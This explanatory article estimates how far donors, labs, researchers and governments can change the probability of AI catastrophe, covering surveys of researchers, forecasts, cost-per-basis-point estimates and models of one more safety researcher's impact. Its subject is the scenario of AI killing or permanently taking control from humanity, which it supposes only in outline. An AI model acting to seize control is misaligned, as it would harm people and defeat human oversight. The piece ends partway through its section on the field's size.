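# How much single labs, governments and coalitions can change the probability of AI catastrophe

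## What it means for one actor to change the probability of catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. People who study this risk disagree about how likely it is and who could reduce it. The candidates include individual donors and researchers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable models, the United States government, and a possible agreement between the United States and China. There are numerical estimates of the effect for many of these actors. Nearly all are personal judgments, some of them supported by a calculation.

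The quantity at issue is a difference between two probabilities:

*counterfactual effect = (probability of catastrophe if the actor takes the action) − (probability of catastrophe if the actor does what it would otherwise have done)*

The second term is the baseline risk. If the baseline is 10% and a new safety rule at one company would bring the risk to 9.9%, the effect of the rule is minus 0.1 percentage points. Both terms include whatever everybody else does in response, which causes most of the difficulty. A grant to a research team has almost no effect if another funder would have paid the same team a month later. A company that holds back a dangerous model for a year removes little risk if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a few months later. This is called replaceability, the degree to which others would do what the actor refrains from doing.

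For small actors the percentage point is too coarse a unit. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, a probability of 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. So the safety rule in the example, if the catastrophe it guards against is an existential one, is worth

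*0.1 percentage points = 10 basis points = 1,000 microdooms.*

An actor may raise the probability of catastrophe rather than lower it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that companies and nations racing to build human-level AI may cut corners, and that the actors who most underestimate the danger are, other things equal, the most likely to deploy. An actor who joins such a race intending to be careful may still speed up the others. People at AI companies have drawn different conclusions about their own part in this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI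 could kill us all?* (2026) reports his view that both Anthropic and OpenAI, his earlier employer, are recklessly racing to build systems they cannot fully control.

### How high the baseline is

The most quoted estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in 2023.

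The answers vary very widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1% and 25%, so half of the respondents answered either 1% or less or 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and only about one in ten answered. It also suspects that researchers at the frontier companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

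Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critique of the 2023 edition, argued that the framing of the question pushed the answers upward. The newer data give some support to the general worry about framing, though on a different topic. Researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked the same about every occupation being open to automation. People whose answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years probably do not hold a firm number for extinction either. A 10% answer also does not mean that extinction is a researcher's main worry. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open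 question.

Professional forecasters give lower probabilities, but they define catastrophe more narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from a standing panel questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such an event by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

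An older exercise compares kinds of forecaster more cleanly. In 2022 the group that became the institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which over 200 people spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the results. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 humans left, at 0.38%, and the domain experts put it at 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the superforecasters gave 2.13% and the experts 12%.

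Individual researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. In a list from August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01%. LeCun's view has changed little since. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he considers talk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and centralized control of AI the bigger danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this is not an official Anthropic estimate and that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly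 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for extinction with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Much of this spread comes from respondents answering different questions. The definition of the outcome matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an outcome such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as catastrophic, and its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 separate risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same effect within a single panel, whose median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, and a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the speed of progress, of one that kills a tenth of humanity by then.

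The time horizon also affects what an estimate means. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate, which Shulman and Thornley use, is also 10%, but for existential catastrophe over a century. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1% a decade, roughly a tenth of what Hubinger has in mind.

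Baseline estimates also depend on what each person expects governments and companies to do. Williams excludes regulation by assumption, but most forecasters do not. Some on the institute's panel expected early warning events to bring protective rules before a tenth of humanity died, and the median panelist gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such baselines already include some government action, so anyone measuring what a government could add has to avoid counting that action twice.

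Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the median audience member chose the 40–60% range before the talks began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI researchers' 5% partly to self-selection. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, giving them all the same definition. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and another group declined to give an estimate.

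So forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question. The XPT gives the best measure of how much, since everyone there forecast the same event by the same date, and the experts' final probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Past cases cannot show how much one actor changes the probability of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, who define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, note that none has ever happened, so estimates cannot rest on long-run frequencies. They use near-misses, statistical models and trends instead, and argue that for many decisions it is enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is stricter, insisting in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that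 somebody could prove or disprove. Her objection applies more strongly to counterfactual effects than to baseline risk. If the century passes safely, people will know that no catastrophe occurred, but not whether some grant or treaty in 2026 made one less likely by 10 basis points, because they cannot observe the world without that grant or treaty.

### Nobody can remove more risk than there is

No actor can reduce the probability of a catastrophe by more than the baseline estimate of that probability. The table below shows this maximum reduction for each respondent, calculated from their estimate by multiplication. Each maximum applies only to the risk named in its row, and these risks differ, so the table does not rank the respondents.

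| Who and when | Outcome and date | Estimate | Most that anyone could remove, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, in a list of August 2025 | AI "doom", definition and date not fixed | under 0.01% | under 1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 humans left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 |
| Median panel expert, mid-2026, slow progress | over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 200 |
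| Domain experts, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 humans left, by 2100 | 3% | 300 |
| Median panel expert, mid-2026, rapid progress | over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 10% | 1,000 |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | extinction, no date | about 50% | about 5,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, in a list of August 2025 | AI "doom", definition and date not fixed | 99.9% | 9,990 |

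If one person puts the risk at 0.4% and another puts it at 40%, a program that removes 10 basis points eliminates a quarter of the risk by the first estimate and one four-hundredth by the second. The two could agree on the 10 basis points only if they disagreed widely about how effective the program is. If they agreed instead that it removes a fiftieth of the risk, the reduction would be 0.8 basis points by the first estimate and 80 by the second. The meaning of any figure for a donor, a company or a state therefore depends on the total risk it assumes, and so does the meaning of any price per basis point. LeCun's estimate of the total risk is below one basis point, so by his estimate no program could remove a whole one.

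The phrase "reduces the risk by 1%" can mean a relative cut of 1% or an absolute cut of one percentage point, and a footnote in the XPT post specifies which meaning applies. The superforecasters put extinction risk at 0.38%, or 3,800 microdooms. A relative cut of 1% would remove 38 microdooms, while a cut of one percentage point would be 10,000, more than the entire risk they estimated.

A high baseline probability of catastrophe leaves room for a large reduction, but does not by itself mean that an actor can achieve one. Someone who puts the probability at 99.9% may well do so because he thinks hardly anything would help. Actors can also raise the probability, and a low baseline leaves more room for that. From 0.4%, an actor can lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points but could in theory raise it by 99.6.

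### The smallness premise

An actor can rank its options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An actor that ranks options by this sum alone, however widely the outcomes vary, is risk neutral. Most people are not risk neutral when the stakes are large. They would accept a coin toss that wins 11 dollars or loses 10, but refuse a bet at the same odds if they had to stake their house.

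The smallness premise is that one actor's possible effect is small compared with the total at stake. This is a reason to treat good works like the 10-dollar toss and simply maximize expected value. The world's prospects depend on thousands of people and institutions, each of which shifts them only slightly, and even a steeply curved scale of values is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch.

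"Small" can mean at least three things here, and an action can be small in one sense but not in another: a small change in the probability of catastrophe, a small change in how the world turns out if the action does make the difference, or a small share of all the resources people spend on the problem.

One donor might pay for malaria nets that almost certainly save 8,300 lives, while another pays for research that lowers the risk of human extinction by one microdoom, or one in a million. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, both gifts prevent 8,300 expected deaths among them. The first gift makes a small difference to a world that otherwise goes on as before. The second donor may also have a small budget, but in the simplest case their gift has a one in a million chance of deciding whether everyone lives, and otherwise changes nothing.

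An actor's share of total spending is a poor guide to how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. On that estimate, a gift of $1 million would have been between 2% and 10% of that year's spending, a large share by the standards of most causes, but it might have changed the probability by only a few microdooms (chances in a million) or not at all.

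Whether the premise applies to the second donor therefore depends on how smallness is measured. A microdoom is easily small enough as a change in the world's overall probability of catastrophe, but not when measured by what is at stake in the one case where the gift makes the difference. The effect of an actor that could change the risk by whole percentage points might not be small even by the first measure.

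## A donor: what it costs to remove one basis point of risk

In November 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, how much they would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. A funder could use such a price to decide which causes to drop. Ord, for example, puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so a program that removed all of it would be worth at most a hundredth of what the funder would pay to remove a whole basis point.

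Zhang answered his own question with several funding bars, the highest prices a funder should accept. He was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if further study was unlikely to change the estimated effect much. For a grant that could not wait, he leaned toward paying about $300 million. At $1 billion he weakly leaned against funding the work itself, though he would have paid for research into it and for early-stage versions. Far above $10 billion he was against. These prices cover existential risk from every source, not only AI, and he defines that risk more broadly than extinction, as any catastrophe that permanently leaves intelligent life from Earth with less than half the value it could otherwise have had.

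He extrapolated the lowest figure from a single project, which he did not name. Funders had gone from rejecting it to approving it within a few years, although nobody had learned much new about it. For the higher figures, he allowed for his own optimism about the project and for more money arriving later. A friend of his divided all the money available to effective altruist donors by the remaining risk, adjusted for the next dollar achieving less than the average one, and got a slightly lower figure.

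In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the numbers were off the cuff. He saw more reasons to think the true price was above his estimates than below them, and he worried that others would build on his guesses, as some have. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) mentions an unpublished document in which Thomas Kwa worked back from Zhang's estimate to price many other things. SoGive, a charity adviser, took the median of the forum answers, roughly $1 billion per basis point, as a tentative standard. Two later figures may therefore agree only because they share a source.

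Three people who replied to Zhang used different methods, and their estimates differed by a factor of up to about 40. Oliver Habryka's very rough gut estimate was $1 billion per basis point. Zach Stein-Perlman first thought that $50 million of well-directed money could buy a basis point. He then considered whether he would take $100 million from existing organizations in exchange for one basis point, decided he absolutely would not, and halved his estimate to $25 million.

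William Kiely estimated that removing one basis point of extinction risk costs $34–340 million. He wrote down the conclusion first, which he himself called the wrong method. He started from a rating by Ben Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund for work on existential risk, to do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants to the best global health charities. Those charities save a child's life for about $4,250, so by Todd's rating the fund does as much good as saving a life for every $42.50 to $425 it grants. With 8 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 expected deaths, and preventing them at that rate costs $34–340 million.

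*800,000 × $4,250 ÷ 100 = $34 million, and 800,000 × $4,250 ÷ 10 = $340 million.*

The result can be no more reliable than Todd's rating. Kiely also counted only the people who would die in an extinction within the next hundred years. If Todd was considering future generations too, some of the good he attributed to the fund did not come from saving present lives, and removing a basis point of risk would cost more.

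### A bar is not an effect

The largest commonly quoted figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In an early 2021 interview, she mentioned $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point, which is 200 times Zhang's comfortable bar.

The two numbers conflict less than they seem to. Cotra's came from research on faster responses to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy looked at because the case for it seemed robust and it could absorb a lot of money. She called the figure conservative and thought work on AI was more cost-effective. The foundation wanted a lower bound on how much good its "last dollar" would do, because a funder that plans to give away its whole fortune should turn down any grant today that does less good than the last dollar it will spend. In the same weeks, Cotra (2021) wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer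 session, that she was still trying to work out how much that last dollar would reduce risk.

A funder's bar is its rule for accepting grants, and it doesn't measure how much those grants change the probability of catastrophe. A funder with a bar of $1 billion per basis point may make most of its grants at a far lower cost per basis point. Habryka, who gave that figure, thought the projects under way in 2021 were definitely more cost-effective than that, but he saw little hope of expanding them drastically while keeping them so. If a funder's estimates are wrong, it can also have a strict bar and no effect on the risk at all.

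Some of the published numbers are neither bars nor effects. They give the value of a basis point. One forum user, Khorton, multiplied 7 billion people by the $5,000 it costs to save a life through health charities and took a ten-thousandth of the product, which gives $3.5 billion. Sempere, in his own reply from 2021, added future people. He assumed a constant population and discounted each later year at a fixed rate:

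*value of one basis point = 0.0001 × population × dollars per person ÷ discount rate*

With 7 billion people, $5,000 and a rate of 5%, removing one basis point of risk is worth $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 and a rate of 3%, it is worth $333 billion, and lowering that rate to 0.01% raises the value to $100 trillion. None of these inputs measures what a grant can achieve.

Sempere now thinks that confusing the value of a basis point with its price has inflated the valuation of projects. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he would be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500. He argues that donors need to know the value of a basis point when choosing between existential risk and global health, but when choosing among existential risk projects they need to know the lowest price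 at which anyone can buy the next one. He reads Cotra's $20 billion per basis point as a threshold for beating global health. Someone who accepts that threshold can still expect to find basis points for much less.

In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities compared spending on risk reduction with spending on health. Its threshold was 1.5 basis points of risk removed per $1 billion, or about $670 million per basis point. At that rate, the risk work does about ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, so it is slightly misleading to treat the threshold as a break-even point, as people sometimes do. The inputs were so uncertain that the researchers regarded anything within a factor of ten as a tie.

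The threshold assumes risk neutrality and counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, with a population and quality of life about the same as today's or slightly better. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Eight billion people over 150 years live 1.2 trillion years, and one basis point of that is 120 million years. If removing one basis point of risk costs $1 billion, each $1,000 gains 120 years of life. Bed nets gain about 19 healthy years per $1,000 in the same model, so removing 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is a little over nine times better. The two would be equal at about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion, or roughly $6 billion per basis point. By this measure, paying Cotra's $20 billion for one basis point does less good than buying bed nets, unless later generations count too.

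What else a donor could fund matters as much as the price per basis point. Rethink Priorities also modeled campaigns to free hens from cages. Under its estimates of how much hens can suffer, risk work would have to remove nine or ten basis points per $1 billion to be as cost-effective as those campaigns, which is close to Zhang's figure of $100 million per basis point.

### Ways of estimating the effect

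Sempere's review covers ten ways to estimate how a grant affects existential risk. SoGive commissioned it several years ago, but he published it only in July 2026, describing it as very old work.

Randomized trials are the standard in medicine and global health, but using them to measure a reduction in catastrophic risk would require several copies of the world. Trials also let each party to a joint success claim all the credit. Shapley values correct this by averaging what a contributor adds to every possible combination of the other contributors. To calculate them, an evaluator would have to know how the century would turn out without each combination of funders, researchers and officials, so Sempere considers this method even less possible than a trial. He keeps both as ideals, but in practice he suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a success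 depends on.

Natural experiments are less demanding. For example, a fellowship could compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Sempere thinks good natural experiments are unlikely, because most projects in this field are one of a kind or have few participants. Even a good one would measure effects on careers or publications, and someone would still have to guess how those affect the risk.

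He rejects two methods that funders use. The first is scoring projects on a checklist, which is easy, but a project with twice the score need not be twice as valuable. The second, using another funder's decisions as the benchmark, is little better, because the Long-Term Future Fund spent only about an hour on each grant, and funders who defer to one another may all refuse a project because none of the others has funded it. He accepts expert intuition in moderation, mainly because there is not yet enough else to rely on.

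An evaluator can also estimate the effect directly, by multiplying the chances of success at each step of a project by the size of the benefit. Sempere rates this only as a maybe, because other people may not accept the numbers and the evaluator may not believe them either. He gives the same rating to asking several people how much more valuable one project is than another, which captures their intuitions but takes time and doesn't reveal the reasons behind their answers. He recommends counting intermediate products, such as research papers adjusted for quality, and setting thresholds that make a decision obvious.

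He proposes three thresholds. They use extinction as a simplification and cover the next hundred years or so.

The most ambitious figure comes from dividing all the capital available for reducing existential risk, which he puts at $3–15 billion, by the total risk, which he puts at 7–30%. If the community could eliminate the risk by spending all its capital, that would be a good outcome, and the average price would be about $5.4 million per basis point. For instance, $9 billion and a risk of 18% give $5 million per basis point. He thinks funders should eagerly take any opportunity this cheap. If the available capital grew tenfold, the figure would too, even if no project had become better or worse.

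At the other end, Sempere imagines the largest effort humanity could conceivably make against a threat like misaligned AI. In this scenario, 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. This costs around $3 billion per basis point, with a range from $400 million to $23 billion. Sempere would refuse to fund a project that cost more per basis point, because at that price even the whole world could not pay to solve the problem. He concedes that this limit does not strictly apply to a small donor, who may value the future more. Cotra's floor of $20 billion is well above his central figure but still within the range.

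Of the three thresholds, the middle one comes closest to estimating an effect. Sempere guesses that people working on AI safety have together reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. He also guesses that there are 300 to 10,000 of them, who have worked for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion. If they reduced the risk by half a percentage point, that would be $20 million per basis point. His full range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive's editors thought the community might be smaller and more effective than he assumed, which would lower the cost, but they also suspected that each person costs more.

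The estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. Sempere's guesses give a median of $27 million per basis point but a mean of $94 billion, because in a few of the simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing and each basis point was extremely expensive. Averaging basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, equivalent to about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor who wants the largest expected reduction in risk for a fixed sum should use this last figure. Dividing the budget by the mean price would underestimate the expected reduction more than ten thousandfold.

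These estimates leave out harm. Sempere counted only the positive part of the community's effect because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless, but he is not sure that the total effect is positive. People from the community helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and drawing attention to the power of AI may have attracted less scrupulous investors. One of his replies is that AI already has this attention, so further safety work can add little to it.

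Rethink Priorities did include the possibility of harm. In one of its scenarios, a project has a 90% chance of having some effect and removes 1 to 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion if it works as intended. If any effect has a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected reduction is 3.2 basis points per $1 billion. At 45%, it falls to 1.5, even though harmful effects are assumed to be smaller than beneficial ones. A donor who is even slightly averse to making things worse would rather do nothing than fund the project at 45%. The price per basis point doesn't show this risk of harm because it is based only on the average effect.

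### What $10 million buys

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The foundation has not published an estimate of what the grant does to the probability of catastrophe. For any assumed price the calculation is simple:

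*microdooms removed = 100 × grant ÷ price per basis point*

At $100 million per basis point, $10 million removes a tenth of a basis point, or 10 microdooms. At $20 billion per basis point, the same $10 million removes 0.05 microdooms, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 20 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other cost figures.

| Figure | Dollars per basis point | What the figure is | Microdooms for $10 million |
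|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, ambitious threshold | 5.4 million | a bar, from total money and total risk | 185 |
| Stein-Perlman | 25 million | a guess at what well-directed money can buy | 40 |
| Sempere, AI safety research | 27 million (median) | a guessed average effect | 37 |
| Kiely | 34–340 million | worked back from a rating of grants | 3–29 |
| Zhang, comfortable | 100 million | a bar | 10 |
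| Zhang, time-sensitive | 300 million | a bar | 3.3 |
| Rethink Priorities | 670 million | ten times as good as bed nets | 1.5 |
| Zhang, leaning against; Habryka | 1 billion | a bar; a gut estimate | 1 |
| Sempere, outer limit | 3 billion | a bar, from the largest possible effort | 0.3 |
| Cotra | 20 billion | a conservative floor, from pathogen research | 0.05 |

The figures in the last column differ by up to a factor of 3,700, mostly because they measure different things. A funder could accept Cotra's floor, Zhang's bar and Stein-Perlman's guess without contradiction. Only Stein-Perlman's figure and Sempere's figure for AI safety research are direct guesses at how much risk a given sum would remove. For a bar, the last column shows the least a grant must achieve to qualify.

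The most recent of these figures also needs correcting. Sempere cites another Rethink Priorities model, whose default settings assume that a project costing $8–20 billion would remove 0.6% of existential risk, and he converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is absolute, it equals 60 basis points, and the cost is $133–333 million per basis point. The corrected figure is close to Zhang's lower bars, though Rethink Priorities offered the settings as an illustration, not a forecast.

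### Funding in 2026

Zhang and the others were guessing about a much smaller field than today's. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and growing the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

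Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for small public grants, also lists the other funders. Its entries total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The second-largest amount for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, follows with $200 million.

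Both totals are rough and probably too high. Some money is counted twice, when one funder gives it to another and again when the second passes it on. The OpenAI Foundation's amount is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. The bulletin also counts all $35 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave in 2025, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the share for AI at 86%. But the growth is far larger than these errors.

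Nobody appears to have replaced the 2021 prices. Sempere's estimates are the newest in print, but he worked them out years before publishing them, using a 2022 headcount of the field and a figure of about $10 billion for Open Philanthropy's fortune. Coefficient Giving writes that it turns down many good proposals, so it clearly has a bar for funding, but it does not express that bar in basis points. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post from October 2025, it told outside donors that they could typically expect opportunities two to five times as good, partly because its main backer, Good Ventures, is badly placed to support some organizations. Donors can use that ratio to compare one donor's options with another's, but they cannot convert it into a change in the probability of catastrophe without a price for at least one of the grants.

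### Why a $10 billion funder cannot use the same price

The cost of removing a basis point of risk cannot be the same for a $10 million grant as for a sum a thousand times larger. Suppose a new funder arrives with $10 billion, more than five times what the whole field expects to spend in 2026. At a constant $100 million per basis point, the money would remove 100 basis points, or one percentage point. But superforecasters in 2022 put the entire risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 38 basis points, which would take only $3.8 billion to eliminate at that price. At Sempere's ambitious $5.4 million per basis point, the $10 billion would remove more than 18 percentage points, which exceeds the median AI researcher's estimate of the total risk.

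Sensible funders buy the cheapest basis points first, so each further one costs more. Simon Skade's reply to Zhang's question illustrates this. He assumed that effective altruist donors had $50 billion in total and that the remaining existential risk over the next hundred years was 10%, and guessed how high the risk would be if they lost various amounts. He guessed that losing everything would raise it to 17%. The differences between his guesses give a price per basis point for each slice of the money.

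| Slice of the $50 billion | Risk before and after | Basis points removed | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 17% → 12% | 500 | 60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 12% → 10.8% | 120 | 83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 10.8% → 10.35% | 45 | 111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 10.35% → 10.13% | 22 | 136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 10.13% → 10% | 13 | 154 million |

These are one person's guesses, and he warned that they might be quite wrong, but they are still useful for showing how the price of a basis point rises as more is spent. The average over the whole fortune is $71 million, less than half the price at the end. Skade proposed $154 million as his bar because a further gift competes with the last slice of spending. On his curve, a new $10 billion would start at about that price and get more expensive from there, so it would remove fewer than 65 basis points.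 Sempere's figure for AI safety research is an average over everything the community has done so far, so it is optimistic as an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve.

Some evidence suggests that shortages of staff and large recipients make further basis points expensive. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder with $10 billion would have to find more than 60 recipients able to use as much as Resolution, the largest recipient Coefficient Giving has found. Small grants do not solve this. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field and pays for their first projects, made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, according to Manifund, or about $7,000 each. At that size, $10 billion would take 1.4 million grants.

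Small projects can still lack money even when large funders can't find enough projects to support. Manifund's grantmaking.ai, a new scheme for small grants, drew 581 applications in its first round. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the available $1 million paid for 33. Funding the other 58 at the same average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. That would be a good use of a modest donor's money if the reviewers were right, but it would use only about 0.02% of a $10 billion funder's money.

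Returns may also increase with spending over some range. A large funder can pay for an institution that no small donor could start, or commit for long enough that people leave well-paid jobs to join it. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan for bigger budgets for this reason. It also expects much more philanthropic money and wants organizations to grow before it arrives, because hiring and planning take time however much money is available later. If that is right, spending $1 billion a year for ten years removes a different amount of risk than spending $10 billion in one year, so the cost per basis point depends on how quickly the money is spent.

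Finally, a funder of this size changes what other funders do. If it paid for all the technical safety research that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supported, its counterfactual effect would be whatever Coefficient Giving did with the money it saved, which would go to grants it had ranked lower. Sempere similarly says that if another billionaire fully funded technical AI safety, evaluators would have to update or discard his threshold.

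## A researcher: estimates in millionths

If the AI safety field has a greater shortage of people than of projects, one more researcher might achieve more than one more grant. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses three models to estimate the effect of one additional researcher. Its author calls the models extremely naive and simple, and they assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

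### Three models of one more career

The diminishing-returns model has three inputs: a current workforce of 350 people, an "ideal" workforce of 100,000, and the risk that the ideal workforce would remove compared with nobody working on the problem, which the author sets at 20 percentage points. Between those two extremes, the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The author describes the curve in words only, but a simple formula fits the description:

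*risk removed by n people = 20 percentage points × ln(1 + n) ÷ ln(1 + 100,000)*

Going from 350 to 351 people lowers the risk by 49.4 microdooms, which the author reports as 49. Leaving out the ones inside the logarithms gives 49.6. On this curve, every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same 1.2 percentage points, whether from 350 people to 700 or from 35,000 to 70,000. One more person therefore lowers it by about 17,400 microdooms divided by the number of people already there.

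The ideal size has little effect on the estimate. If it were 10 million instead of 100,000, the next career would still avert 35 microdooms. Halving the 20 points, however, would halve every result.

The linear model replaces the curve with a straight line. In this model, going from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms, regardless of how many joined before them.

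The third model covers the people already in the field. It assumes that 350 of them have together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person and the median is 31. Someone at the 10th percentile averts 14, and someone at the 90th averts 269, which is still below the mean. If the top 10% had exactly 90% of the impact, those 35 people would avert about 2,600 microdooms each on average, and the other 315 about 32 each. The published percentiles are slightly less unequal and fit a distribution in which the top 10% have about 85% of the impact.

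For a student choosing a career, a separate career calculation on the same forum recommends using the mean, because newcomers do not know where in the distribution they will fall. One reader objected that people can partly predict this, for instance from their published research or a place in a top PhD program. That seems right, and it implies using a number well below the mean for most people.

Another reader of that calculation pointed out that the mean also overstates what the next person adds, just as Sempere's average overstates what the next dollar adds. On the logarithmic curve, for example, the first 350 people avert an average of 291 microdooms each, while the 351st averts 49.

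The same reader suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort cuts risk by a relative amount, perhaps 5–10%. If the risk is 20%, that is 1 to 2 percentage points per doubling, close to the 1.2 in the diminishing-returns model. The agreement is mild support for the model at best, since both numbers are guesses from one small community. Another reader doubted that anyone could work out the shape of the curve. Returns might even increase over some range, because a brilliant researcher who could never solve the problem alone might solve it with an entire organization around them.

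### How many people there are

The figure of 350 is badly out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 do technical work and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy.

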